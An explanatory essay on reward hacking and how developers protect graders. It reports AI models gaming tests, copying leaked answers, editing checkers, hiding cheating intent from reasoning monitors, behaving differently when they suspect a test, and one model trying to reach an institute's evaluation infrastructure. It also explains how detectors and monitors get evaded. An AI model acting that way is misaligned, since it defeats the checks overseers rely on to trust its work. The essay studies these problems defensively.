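When a task ends, a grader looks for cheating while the model independently writes its confession. Each states how likely its findings are to stand and how likely the other is to report the same thing. What happens next depends on whether they agree:

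| Grader | Confession | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no cheating | Admits none | Accept the result, with an occasional random audit |
| Finds cheating | Admits none | A more powerful checker decides; if the grader was right, the confession loses reward |
| Finds no cheating | Admits cheating | The checker decides; if the confession was right, the grader loses reward |
| Finds cheating | Admits the same cheating | The checker confirms the match, and training discourages the cheating |

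The grader keeps a record of every trick that the checker confirms, so old tricks become harder to reuse. Audits are the only defence against a trick that the grader misses and the model does not admit, and they help only if the auditor recognises the trick. If audits cover 2% of apparently clean results, a model that uses such a trick 100 times has a 13% chance of never being audited on any of them.

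The design assumes that the last checker is right. The proposal gives this checker more computing power, the earlier reports and the option of asking a person, but the checker can still be wrong, and nothing in the system would correct it. Stated probabilities don't solve this, because the scoring rule rewards the model for predicting the checker's ruling. If the checker wrongly rejects 90% of true confessions to a trick, the model scores best by stating a probability of 0.1. Learning to predict these rulings could even help the model cheat, since the same parameters learn which tricks the checkers miss and do the task.

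## Training experiments in which the grader is hidden or protected

A model can get past a grader without altering it or reading its code if it learns which tricks the grader misses. A grader is therefore fully secure only if the model cannot alter it, read its rules or work them out from its scores. Developers have become fairly good at preventing alteration. Stopping a model from working out the rules is much harder, because training is supposed to pass information from the grader to the model.

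### Graders that a model cannot alter

While preparing to train Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, the AI company Reflection moved the grading program for tasks that involve running commands on a computer out of the model's environment and into a separate one. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the shared environment did not resist reward hacking well. In software tasks, the model submits only a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch in a separate environment, and anything else the model changed is not carried over.

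Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. A trick tried once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times in that run, so Reflection attacked its graders before training. For software tasks, an agent listed the instructions' requirements before seeing the hidden tests. It then checked that breaking each requirement would make some test fail, and tried to pass with incomplete work. For command-line tasks, another agent received a catalogue of reward hacks and tried to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection discarded every task in which this agent succeeded. It also deleted later project history that could contain the official fix, which is where the models in Gui's study looked first.

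*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark that treats the code it grades as potentially hostile. Coding agents receive chains of 5 to 15 dependent requests. After each request, the benchmark copies the agent's files into a separate container (an isolated software environment) and rebuilds the program from its source code, so any prebuilt program the agent left there has no effect. The rebuilt program runs under a user account that cannot write the score or read the expected answers. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the score is zero, so an agent gains nothing by stopping tests from running.

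Isolation does not stop an agent from memorising test answers, because the official tests for many programming languages and file formats are public. Zeng and colleagues therefore also grade on altered versions, such as blockchain tests with different account balances, whose answers the agent has never seen. When the task is to make a program faster, the grader generates new inputs each time. It checks correctness and measures speed on different inputs, so storing answers during one check does not help with the other.

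*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the work in the agent's own container. A language model reads the agent's transcript, runs its code and judges the work against criteria that arrive only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read or edit them. Any changes the agent made to the tests remain in place, but the grader sees them alongside the test results, and the benchmark records signs of tampering. Unlike a separate environment, this protects against altered tests only if the grader notices the changes.

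*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how well such defences work. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, all of which could be solved honestly. In the ordinary version, the grading scripts and some related data were in the agent's workspace, as they are in many public benchmarks. One task was to retrieve certain records from a 50-megabyte log, and OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them. Without that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

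Across all models and tasks, 6.5% of runs contained an exploit, such as an edit to a checker, a faked intermediate result or the use of leaked answers. The benchmark then tried four defences, one at a time and all together:

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Take grading data out of the workspace | 4.1% |
| Randomise file names or markers for each task | 5.2% |
| Run the grader outside, with strict format checks and protected files | 3.8% |
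| Verify that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents solved 83.2% of tasks without the defences and 82.8% with all of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of their shortcuts had been on tasks they could solve properly.

If each defence stopped the same share of exploits regardless of the others, the four together would have left 1.3% of runs with an exploit. They left 0.8%, so they work slightly better in combination. One likely reason is that an agent blocked from one shortcut can take another while any remains open.

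These tests used finished models, and a low rate of exploits is less reassuring during training, which reinforces whatever earns reward. If the remaining exploits earn more reward than honest work, and each round of training doubles their odds, they would grow from 6.5% of attempts to about half in four rounds, or from 0.8% to about half in seven. Reducing exploits in training therefore only delays their spread unless the defences also stop the remaining ones from earning reward.

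The benchmark also included harder versions of its tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to solve honestly. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Opus alone could be due to chance, but an increase in every model is hard to explain that way. A developer who measures cheating on easy tasks will probably underestimate it on hard ones.

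Reinforcement learning also seems to increase cheating. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model. V3, which was later trained mainly to imitate examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which was later trained by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

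The newest of the 13 models is about a year old, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* predicts that each round of hardening will achieve less as models find subtler exploits. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the case shows that isolating a grader is a security problem that gets harder as models get better at breaking into systems.

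### Graders whose rules a model cannot read

Hiding a grader's rules does little against blind search if the test stays the same. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently under test, although they could not perceive that they were being tested. Lehman and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients. They gained fitness for covering more of the trail and lost some for stepping off it. They could sense food beneath them and which way to turn, but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to walk one step too far. However, one run produced an organism that achieved a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end.

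This organism did what the researchers wanted, so it was not gaming the test. But it shows how selection can build a fixed fact about a test into a system that cannot observe that fact. Organisms that happened to stop near the right place scored better and left more offspring, and after enough generations their code contained the length of the trail. A coding model could acquire the answers to a fixed set of hidden tests in the same way.

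Varying the length of the trail would have prevented memorisation, but in Ofria's experiment varying the inputs was not enough. His final method worked because it measured replication in the environment where the organisms lived, so they had no separate test to get past.

Blind search can also find flaws that nobody knows about. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved programs to play the video game Q\*bert, and one found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and points kept coming. The exploit raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of the bug.

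Hiding the grading criteria may also lead agents to cheat when they would otherwise have worked honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also linked its tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Agents could check their own work in the first four steps, but from the fifth step on, the grader used data or limits that they could not see. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and rose sharply at five. The paper attributes this jump to agents having more reason to take a shortcut when they cannot tell whether their work will pass. The jump occurred in all four families of tasks, which supports this explanation. But the fifth step also comes later in the chain and involves a different kind of work, so hiding the criteria may not be the whole cause.

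Zeng and colleagues reduce this problem by giving agents the specification, and often some public tests, but hiding the tests used for grading. In a task on laying out web pages, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of one type of element wrong. Only 2 public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden ones. The hidden tests caught an honest mistake, and they would also have caught a program written only to pass the public tests. As with the bank that kept its loan threshold secret, hiding does the least harm when agents can pass by doing good work, without knowing what is hidden.

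A system that reasons about its grader raises a different problem, because it can act on a guess about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a late o3 checkpoint, and whether it kept its promise depended largely on invented documents about a grader it never saw.

The model showed the same tendency in trivial matters. Some of the documents stated, for example, that users preferred one style of loop and the grader another. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more and more with the grader over the training run. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties and neither was a grader, its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This is a useful control because if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents more thoroughly, the effect should have grown for every pair.

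Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Opposite beliefs about the grader changed the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points. In versions that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, the change was 86 points. Learning to cheat therefore seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader rewards, including in situations unlike those where it learned to cheat.

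Hiding the grading rules from a model that tries to guess them makes its guesses less accurate but does not stop it from guessing. Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. A wrong guess can be harmless, or even useful if the model believes the grader rewards honesty when it does not. But the good behaviour lasts only as long as the belief. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI safety test turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them even after they had found the answers.

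### Detectors that become part of the reward

Developers who can detect some cheating can withhold the reward whenever they detect it. Reflection did this with Beam. When a submission passed the tests, a language model checked it for reward hacking, and any submission flagged as a hack earned nothing. But cheats that the detector misses still earn full reward, so training can teach the model to avoid detection instead of not to cheat.

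Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, demonstrate this with a very small model that answers simple questions. A right answer earns 1 point. The reward has a deliberate flaw, which is that each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" in an answer about colour earns another 0.1. A detector flags three of these words but misses "indeed". Suppose the penalty for a flagged answer is 0.5:

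| Answer | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With no penalty, the model learned to use both "actually" and "indeed" often, but when flagged answers were penalized, it learned to consistently say "indeed", which was not flagged. Ward and colleagues built six small environments with blind spots like this one. They also tried filtering, or leaving flagged answers out of training, with much the same result. Filtering stops training from reinforcing the flagged answers, but "indeed" still gets more reward than a plain answer.

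Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Judging the run by the model's reasoning would therefore have overstated the improvement. Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning for this reason.

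A model's reasoning is an incomplete record of its behaviour, even when no one penalises that reasoning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with visible reasoning explained their exploits in 72% of cases, often describing them as a sensible way to save time, so a monitor looking for such explanations would have missed the other 28%. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

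### Routing what a detector finds

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector without making it part of the reward. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Their method, gradient routing, uses the detector to decide which parameters to adjust.

The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. When the detector finds no cheating in an attempt, training adjusts both adapters. When it finds cheating, training adjusts only the forget adapter, at double strength. The reward is the same either way. "Actually" and "indeed" both still earn 1.1, so the reward doesn't favor the word that the detector misses. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter, which ideally removes the cheating.

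The model also has to work after the forget adapter is removed, so Ward and colleagues train it part of the time with the adapter switched off, usually on a related task where it cannot cheat.

Their largest reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the Countdown number puzzle. The model had to return a solution and a program to test it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by switching to an easier puzzle. The detector caught every replaced test and none of the other cheats.

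| Training method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | Most attempts, by replacing the test |
| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26%, by deleting the rule |
| Both adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| Gradient routing, forget adapter still in place | Up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| Gradient routing, forget adapter deleted | Almost none |

The penalty eliminated the cheat that the detector could identify, but the model cheated in other ways about a quarter of the time. A developer who relied on that detector would have measured a cheating rate of zero. The routed model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when tested on a version that left no room for cheating. This improvement roughly matched that of the best alternatives.

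It is less clear why deleting the forget adapter also removes cheats that the detector never found. In the puzzle experiment, those cheats hardly appeared. A model that already gets full reward by replacing the test has little to gain from another trick. In some of the small environments, however, undetected cheating continued throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still removed most of it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may learn features common to all the cheats, so that an undetected cheat changes the retain adapter less, but they describe their evidence as limited.

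The method can fail if every attempt becomes a cheat, because there is then no honest work left to reinforce. It can also lose useful skills, which may end up in the forget adapter and be deleted with it. When Ward and colleagues left out the training done with that adapter switched off, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments. Even with that training, the method often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. Deleting the adapter may also leave undetected cheats in place if they have little in common with the detected ones.

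In another experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters learned by imitating recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of these attempts were cheats, and the researchers labelled a fifth of the cheats. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained on data with every cheat removed. Ward and colleagues point out that never cheating on request is not obviously desirable, because it means the model ignored an instruction. Without the instruction, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary use. Each method had only one training run, and the labelled cheats were a random sample, whereas a real detector tends to miss particular kinds.

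The reinforcement learning experiments were small by current standards, with models of at most 8 billion parameters that answered in a single turn. The detectors followed simple rules, and Ward and colleagues chose settings in which a penalty was known to fail. They did not measure how often penalties fail in practice, so Reflection's judge may well have prevented more cheating than it taught. Whether it did depends on how easily a model can find a cheat that the judge misses, and isolating the grader reduces the number of such cheats.

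A developer can also keep one detector out of training and use it only to measure how much gaming remains. If the developer compares several runs and keeps the one the detector flags least, there is still some selection for evading the detector. But choosing the best of eight runs reveals at most three bits of information about the detector, far less than giving its verdict on each of 100 million attempts during training.

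### Models that suspect a test

A hidden evaluation shows how a model normally behaves only if the model treats it like normal use, so a clean result is weaker evidence the more often the model suspects a test. Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts, its model Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

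Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 29 of 100 cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in the other 71 is less than one in a thousand. If it suspects a test in 95 cases, the chance of seeing none in the other five is 59%. At that higher rate of suspicion, the evaluator would need about 1,400 cases to learn as much as from 100 at the lower rate.

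This assumption is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. But some models do act on the suspicion. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript, chosen as an illustration, in which GPT-5.5 was told of a conflict between users and a grader, took it to be a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted. For this reason, they trained beliefs into their models instead of stating them in the prompt.

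A model's suspicion that it is being tested also matters less if it is just as common in real use, because the model then cannot use it to tell tests from real conversations, and its cautious behaviour should carry over. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one. More realistic tests help by bringing the rate of suspicion in tests closer to the rate in real use.

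Training against bad behaviour in tests has a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues warn that it may teach a reward-seeker only what graders reward in those settings, so the model would do better on similar tests without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

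The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should keep testing models before release but rely more on gradual release and on monitoring in real use. This resembles Ofria's solution of measuring his organisms where they lived. However, misbehaviour in real use can do harm before anyone detects it, a risk that his experiment did not have.

### How strong a system each protection can withstand

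Preventing the model from altering the grader has the best support. Running the grader outside the model's environment and protecting its files reduced exploits by about two-fifths on its own in models at or near the 2025 frontier. Reflection considered a separate grader necessary for a model of 501 billion parameters. This protection should keep working against more capable models as long as they cannot break the isolation. It does not stop cheats that the grader accepts while working as designed.

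Hiding the grader works against a system that would memorise particular test cases, provided that the cases keep changing. If the grader has a flaw that stays the same over many scored attempts, hiding it doesn't stop even the simplest blind search from exploiting that flaw. Hiding is also unreliable against a reward-seeking model that is able to form beliefs about its grader, as the late o3 checkpoint already was.

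The evidence is most limited for preventing a model from learning about the grader through its scores. Gradient routing prevented this in an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a detector with a simple, consistent blind spot. It has not yet been tested on a frontier model that is trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks and can work out on its own what the detector is likely to miss.

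## Whether the conditions carry over from evolution to machine learning

Nature has some protections against gaming that nobody designed, but developers have to build most of the ones used in machine learning. An organism cannot fake having offspring, fair meiosis stops most genes from raising their own chance of being inherited at the expense of others, and human judges are about as clever as the people they judge. Training has these protections only where it works the same way as natural selection.

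### What varies and how credit reaches the parts

| | Natural selection | Breeding | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | Genes | The model's attempts at a task |
| What counts as success | Leaving offspring | A trait the breeder measures | A grader's score for each attempt |
| How credit reaches the parts | Genes in successful organisms leave more copies | Genes in chosen animals leave more copies | A gradient adjusts every parameter separately |
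| Who sets the score | Nobody | The breeder | The developer |

In reinforcement learning, the parameters stay fixed while the model makes a batch of attempts. The training procedure then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make each attempt more likely, and multiplies that adjustment by the attempt's reward, usually after subtracting an average reward. An attempt the model never makes contributes nothing to the update, however well it would have scored.

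Natural selection calculates nothing, but under some conditions it follows the same path as gradient descent, the method of adjusting parameters in small steps along the steepest slope. Suppose every parent in a large population has the same value *x* for some trait, and mutation adds a small random change with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A mutant that differs from its parent by ε leaves more offspring by a fraction of about ε × slope, where the slope is that of the logarithm of fitness. Weighting each mutant by its offspring gives the next generation's average:

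new average = *x* + σ² × slope

This is a gradient step with a learning rate of σ². If σ is 0.01 and the slope is 2, the average moves by 0.0002 per generation. The same result holds for many traits at once if:

- mutations are small, unbiased, independent and equally large for every trait
- fitness changes smoothly and does not depend on what the rest of the population does
- the population is very large, stays clustered around one genome and reproduces without mixing genes.

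Most of these conditions fail in real organisms. A single mutation can delete a whole gene, and sex mixes genes in every generation. Fitness also often depends on the competition. A bacterium that makes both a poison and its antidote does well among unprotected rivals, but once all the survivors carry the antidote, making the poison only wastes energy.

Population size matters most for the comparison with training. With *d* traits and *N* individuals, chance moves the average genome by about σ × √(*d*/*N*) per generation. If a typical mutation changes fitness by 10%, selection moves the average as far as chance does only when *N* is 100 times *d*. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that would take 800 billion variants. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, finds the slope for every parameter using about twice as much computation as running the model. Reinforcement learning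 still has to average over attempts, but a batch of 64 can be enough for a useful step.

Training can reinforce advantages too small for natural selection to act on, including the advantage from exploiting a slight flaw in a grader. But a gradient only strengthens or weakens what the model already does, while a mutation can produce entirely new behavior, as when a GenProg variant deleted its target files. This limit on gradients offers little protection with language models, because their training data describes many tricks and they can work out others.

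### Which natural protections have a counterpart

Reinforcement is the closest equivalent to fitness in training. Neither can be faked, since a behaviour has either been reinforced or it hasn't, just as a gene has either left copies or it hasn't. But this doesn't help developers, who use reinforcement to get working programs or honest answers and, like breeders, depend on a proxy for what they want.

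A model largely doesn't need an equivalent of fair meiosis, because no parameter can leave more copies than another. Developers copy a whole network or none of it, and the gradient adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the same reward. In this respect, a model's parameters are more like hens that a breeder keeps or rejects by the cage.

Sex also reshuffles genes every generation, which makes it difficult for genes that together benefit at the expense of the rest of the body to stay together. Gradient descent does no such reshuffling, so the same parameters stay together throughout training. In theory, some of them could become hard to change because any change would lower the reward. A capable model might also choose its behaviour during training so that the updates preserve its aims, which researchers call gradient hacking.

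The parliament of genes has no counterpart inside a model, because a trick that raises the reward reinforces every parameter that contributed to the trick. Opposition to such a trick has to come from something with a separate reward, such as a monitor.

The argument about human character relied on two limits that are weaker in training. It assumed that judges and deceivers have similar abilities, but a grader may be a fixed program or a much smaller model. It also assumed that evolution can't change many parts of a mind at once without damaging it, whereas a gradient step makes small, coordinated changes to billions of parameters. But unlike human judges, developers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and examine its internal workings.

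### Whether evolution failed to instil its own target

Nate Soares (*A Central AI Alignment Problem*, 2022) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (*AGI Ruin*, 2022) use human evolution as a warning about training AI. For a very long time, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, a signal that nothing could fake. Yet it produced people who use contraception even when they understand genetics. Very few men try to become sperm donors, although a donor can have dozens of children with little effort.

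The argument holds even if people have kept their old drives. Some drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, leave open most of how a person acts. People with these drives once tried unfamiliar plants, and people with much the same drives later eradicated smallpox. If an AI system acquires similarly general drives in training, its behaviour could change dramatically as it becomes more capable, even if the drives stay the same. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of good behaviour later.

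One reply is that there was never a single target for natural selection to instil. Dark peppered moths did better than light ones when soot blackened English trees, and worse when the air became cleaner. "Fitness" only measured how strongly selection favoured each colour. Selection gave people many particular desires, including a desire to care for children, and most people still have them. Parents limited family size through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. If training a model to value human welfare is like selecting for parental care, the precedent is fairly encouraging.

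This reply has weaknesses. Pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy, so infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception. It also may not matter whether selection had one target or many, because a grader also rewards a collection of behaviours that correlate with the developers' objective during training, and some of those correlations may break later.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing evolution with machine learning. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in a system's ability that its good behaviour does not keep up with. Pope points out that evolution shapes genes, which set up a brain, and the brain then learns from experience for a lifetime. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. For most animals, death then erases everything the brain learned.

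Human culture let some of that learning survive. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. Developers put most of their computing power into directly training one large model, instead of running millions of short-lived learners and keeping only a small change to their design.

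The two levels also change what contraception shows. Pope argues that because each brain learned in its own surroundings, ancestral and modern people are products of separate training runs, not one trained system that behaved well in training and differently in use. He sees some risk that AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data could drift away from human values, but he would judge that risk from experiments on AI.

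Pope's objection seems strong against using human history to predict how far a model's behaviour will shift after training. It is weaker against the claim that a system can learn something that merely coincided with the target, since this can also happen in a single training run. Either way, contraception isn't an example of gaming, because a person who uses it scores lower on fitness, whereas a coding model that stores the test answers scores higher on its proxy. Human evolution therefore suggests that selection can produce a system that doesn't aim at the signal that shaped it, which could be good for a developer whose grader has flaws.

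### Whether a trained system aims at high grades

A signal may not have to be ungameable if the system it trains never tries to game it. This is possible because reward changes a model's behavior without necessarily becoming the model's goal. Suppose one coding model's goal is to write programs that work, and another's is to get high grades. A mistake in the tests might mislead the first model, but only the second has a reason to search for mistakes. A stricter grader makes them harder to find, but developers must stay ahead of the second model as its abilities grow. On this view, developers should not build a system that seeks approval and then try to secure the approver against it.

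The argument covers only gaming that comes from a model's aims. GenProg had no aims, and it still found the empty list. Reinforcement can also strengthen a trick that a well-meaning model finds by accident, and may gradually change the model's aims. Nor does the argument establish that training will produce a model that wants working programs. Suppose the tests for 5% of tasks wrongly reject correct programs but accept a trick. On those tasks, a model that wants high grades will earn more reward than one that wants working programs.

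Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this kind of pressure could produce systems that aim at selection itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could do equally well in training:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and seeks selection as a means to it.
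- A third kind of system has a patchwork of narrower drives that together happen to score well.

A fitness-seeker's goal is simple and applies to every task, so training would reinforce it often. A schemer has the same advantage but must also keep track of why it wants to be selected. Scoring well in training never requires that extra reasoning, so it might fade. Redwood Research nevertheless considers it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. Inoculation prompting might prevent them. In this technique, developers tell the model during training to exploit the grader, so a model with good aims can score well by following instructions.

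Fitness-seekers can have different goals. A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants a high reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another kind might care only about the return on a single action, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The two behave alike if all actions share one reward at the end, but the
 second has less reason to cooperate with later actions in a plot. An influence-seeker wants its own way of thinking to shape how the AI behaves once deployed, and will give up reward to achieve this.

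Developers could detect a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model control of its own reward in a sealed environment. A pure reward-seeker should accept even if it knows they will then refuse to release it. An influence-seeker should decline because it wants to be released. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against bad results may simply teach the model to disbelieve it.

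Screening could therefore leave the systems that are hardest to detect. Suppose a check catches 90% of reward-seekers and 20% of influence-seekers, and never rejects a well-intentioned model:

| | Well-intentioned | Reward-seekers | Influence-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good training, before the check | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After the check | 60 | 3 | 8 |
| Mostly bad training, before the check | 5 | 70 | 25 |
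| After the check | 5 | 7 | 20 |

In the first case, 11% of the models that pass are influence-seekers. In the second, 63% are, so a developer who kept retraining until a model passed would probably end up with an influence-seeker. Because the check is the same in both cases, its value depends heavily on how often training produces good models.

These are arguments about what selection could favour, and real models are likely to have mixed motives. In the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. This is some direct evidence, but it doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

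Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seeking AIs are safer than schemers in several ways. Many could be satisfied with few resources, and separate copies would not share a goal if each cared only about its own reward. Developers could also redirect them quickly by changing what earns reward. The most immediate danger is work that looks good only where somebody can check it. Safety research is harder to check than research on making models more capable, so it would probably suffer more.

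### Models of AI populations

Developers also select among whole models by deciding which to release, copy or use as the starting point for the next. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process. Each model holds a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal and a separate true value. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but has a negative true value, whether or not anything intends to deceive.

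If signal and value follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 25% when the correlation is zero and about 10% when it is 0.8. Selection with no correlation raised the share to 35%, while a perfect correlation kept it at zero. Stricter selection made the population settle faster but barely changed where it ended up.

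In a second set of simulations, beliefs came from three clusters, one good, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. This comparison overstates the effect of selection because the neutral cluster, which lies close to zero, also contains beliefs that count as deceptive. Under the strictest selection, adding random mutation raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96 but did not improve true value.

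Eicher then tried several remedies. The evaluators could become better over time, which in the simulation means a rising correlation between signal and value. They could also change the test to target common deceptive beliefs. The differences from an unchanged population were:

| Change | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tests | No clear change | −0.060 | Not given |
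| Better evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

Only the combination of remedies reduced deceptive beliefs without lowering test scores. Eicher concludes that scores improved too, but the paper's results show no such gain. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so mutation and changing tests may not both be necessary. Better evaluators also helped, which is unsurprising because the simulation defines them by how closely their scores follow true value. A developer would first have to find out how to improve that correlation.

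Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study selection among copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In every generation, the environment rewards one choice, and it is the same choice for every copy. Copies that made it reproduce, and the rest disappear. In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in 20%. If each successful copy leaves two descendants, the results are:

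| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction the first time conduct is rewarded |

Always choosing the task is best for a single copy, but it eventually wipes out the line of copies. The line grows fastest when its copies choose each option as often as that option is rewarded, because a mix of choices keeps a single failure from hitting every copy at once. If each copy's reward were drawn independently, always choosing the task would be best for the line too.

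Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reproduce this protection. When Brennan and colleagues trained small networks to repeat their own rewarded actions, the networks moved towards always choosing the action that was rewarded more often. In the selection model, a lineage that behaved this way would fall behind the best one by a factor of at least three per generation. A network that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and kept training on its full history, came very close to the best mixture. Selection on long-run survival therefore gives a different result from training on average reward, even when both use the same information.

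The model also shows how later training can undo good conduct. Suppose people never reward the task in a certain situation, and an agent learns this by counting what they reward. It then moves to a test environment that rewards only the task. Starting from an even prior, the number of further exposures needed is:

| Earlier lessons in good conduct | Until half the copies break the rule | Until one monitored copy has probably broken it |
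|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Giving the agent a hundred times as many lessons delays the full reversal a hundredfold, but delays the first violation by less than a factor of ten. With 1,000 earlier lessons and 100 copies under observation, a violation is likely within about four exposures. Earlier lessons offer less protection if the agent forgets. If each new experience moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven task-only exposures reverse any amount of earlier learning.

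A fixed prohibition would prevent the violations, but it is dangerous if the rule is wrong. In the model, a line that never takes a certain action dies out the first time the environment rewards that action. If the environment rewards it in 5% of cases, the line lasts 20 exposures on average. These results depend on all-or-nothing selection, whereas real developers can usually correct a bad rule without discarding every copy of a model.

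Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when competition would favour AI systems that help people even though helping puts those systems at a disadvantage. Helping makes people better off, but if they then support all AI systems equally, a helpful line is held back by helping while its rivals share the benefit. Selection in this model favours zero alignment unless people direct their support towards aligned systems.

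Targeted support can favour alignment in two ways. People can reward helpful systems in normal times by enough to cover the cost of helping. They can also give helpful systems priority after a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights that every copy uses. In the second case, helping is a form of insurance. With no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

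*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, with a maximum of one. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, *c* is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and *s* is the probability that people correctly support a helpful system and withhold support from a selfish one. The ratio *h* compares a system's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it.

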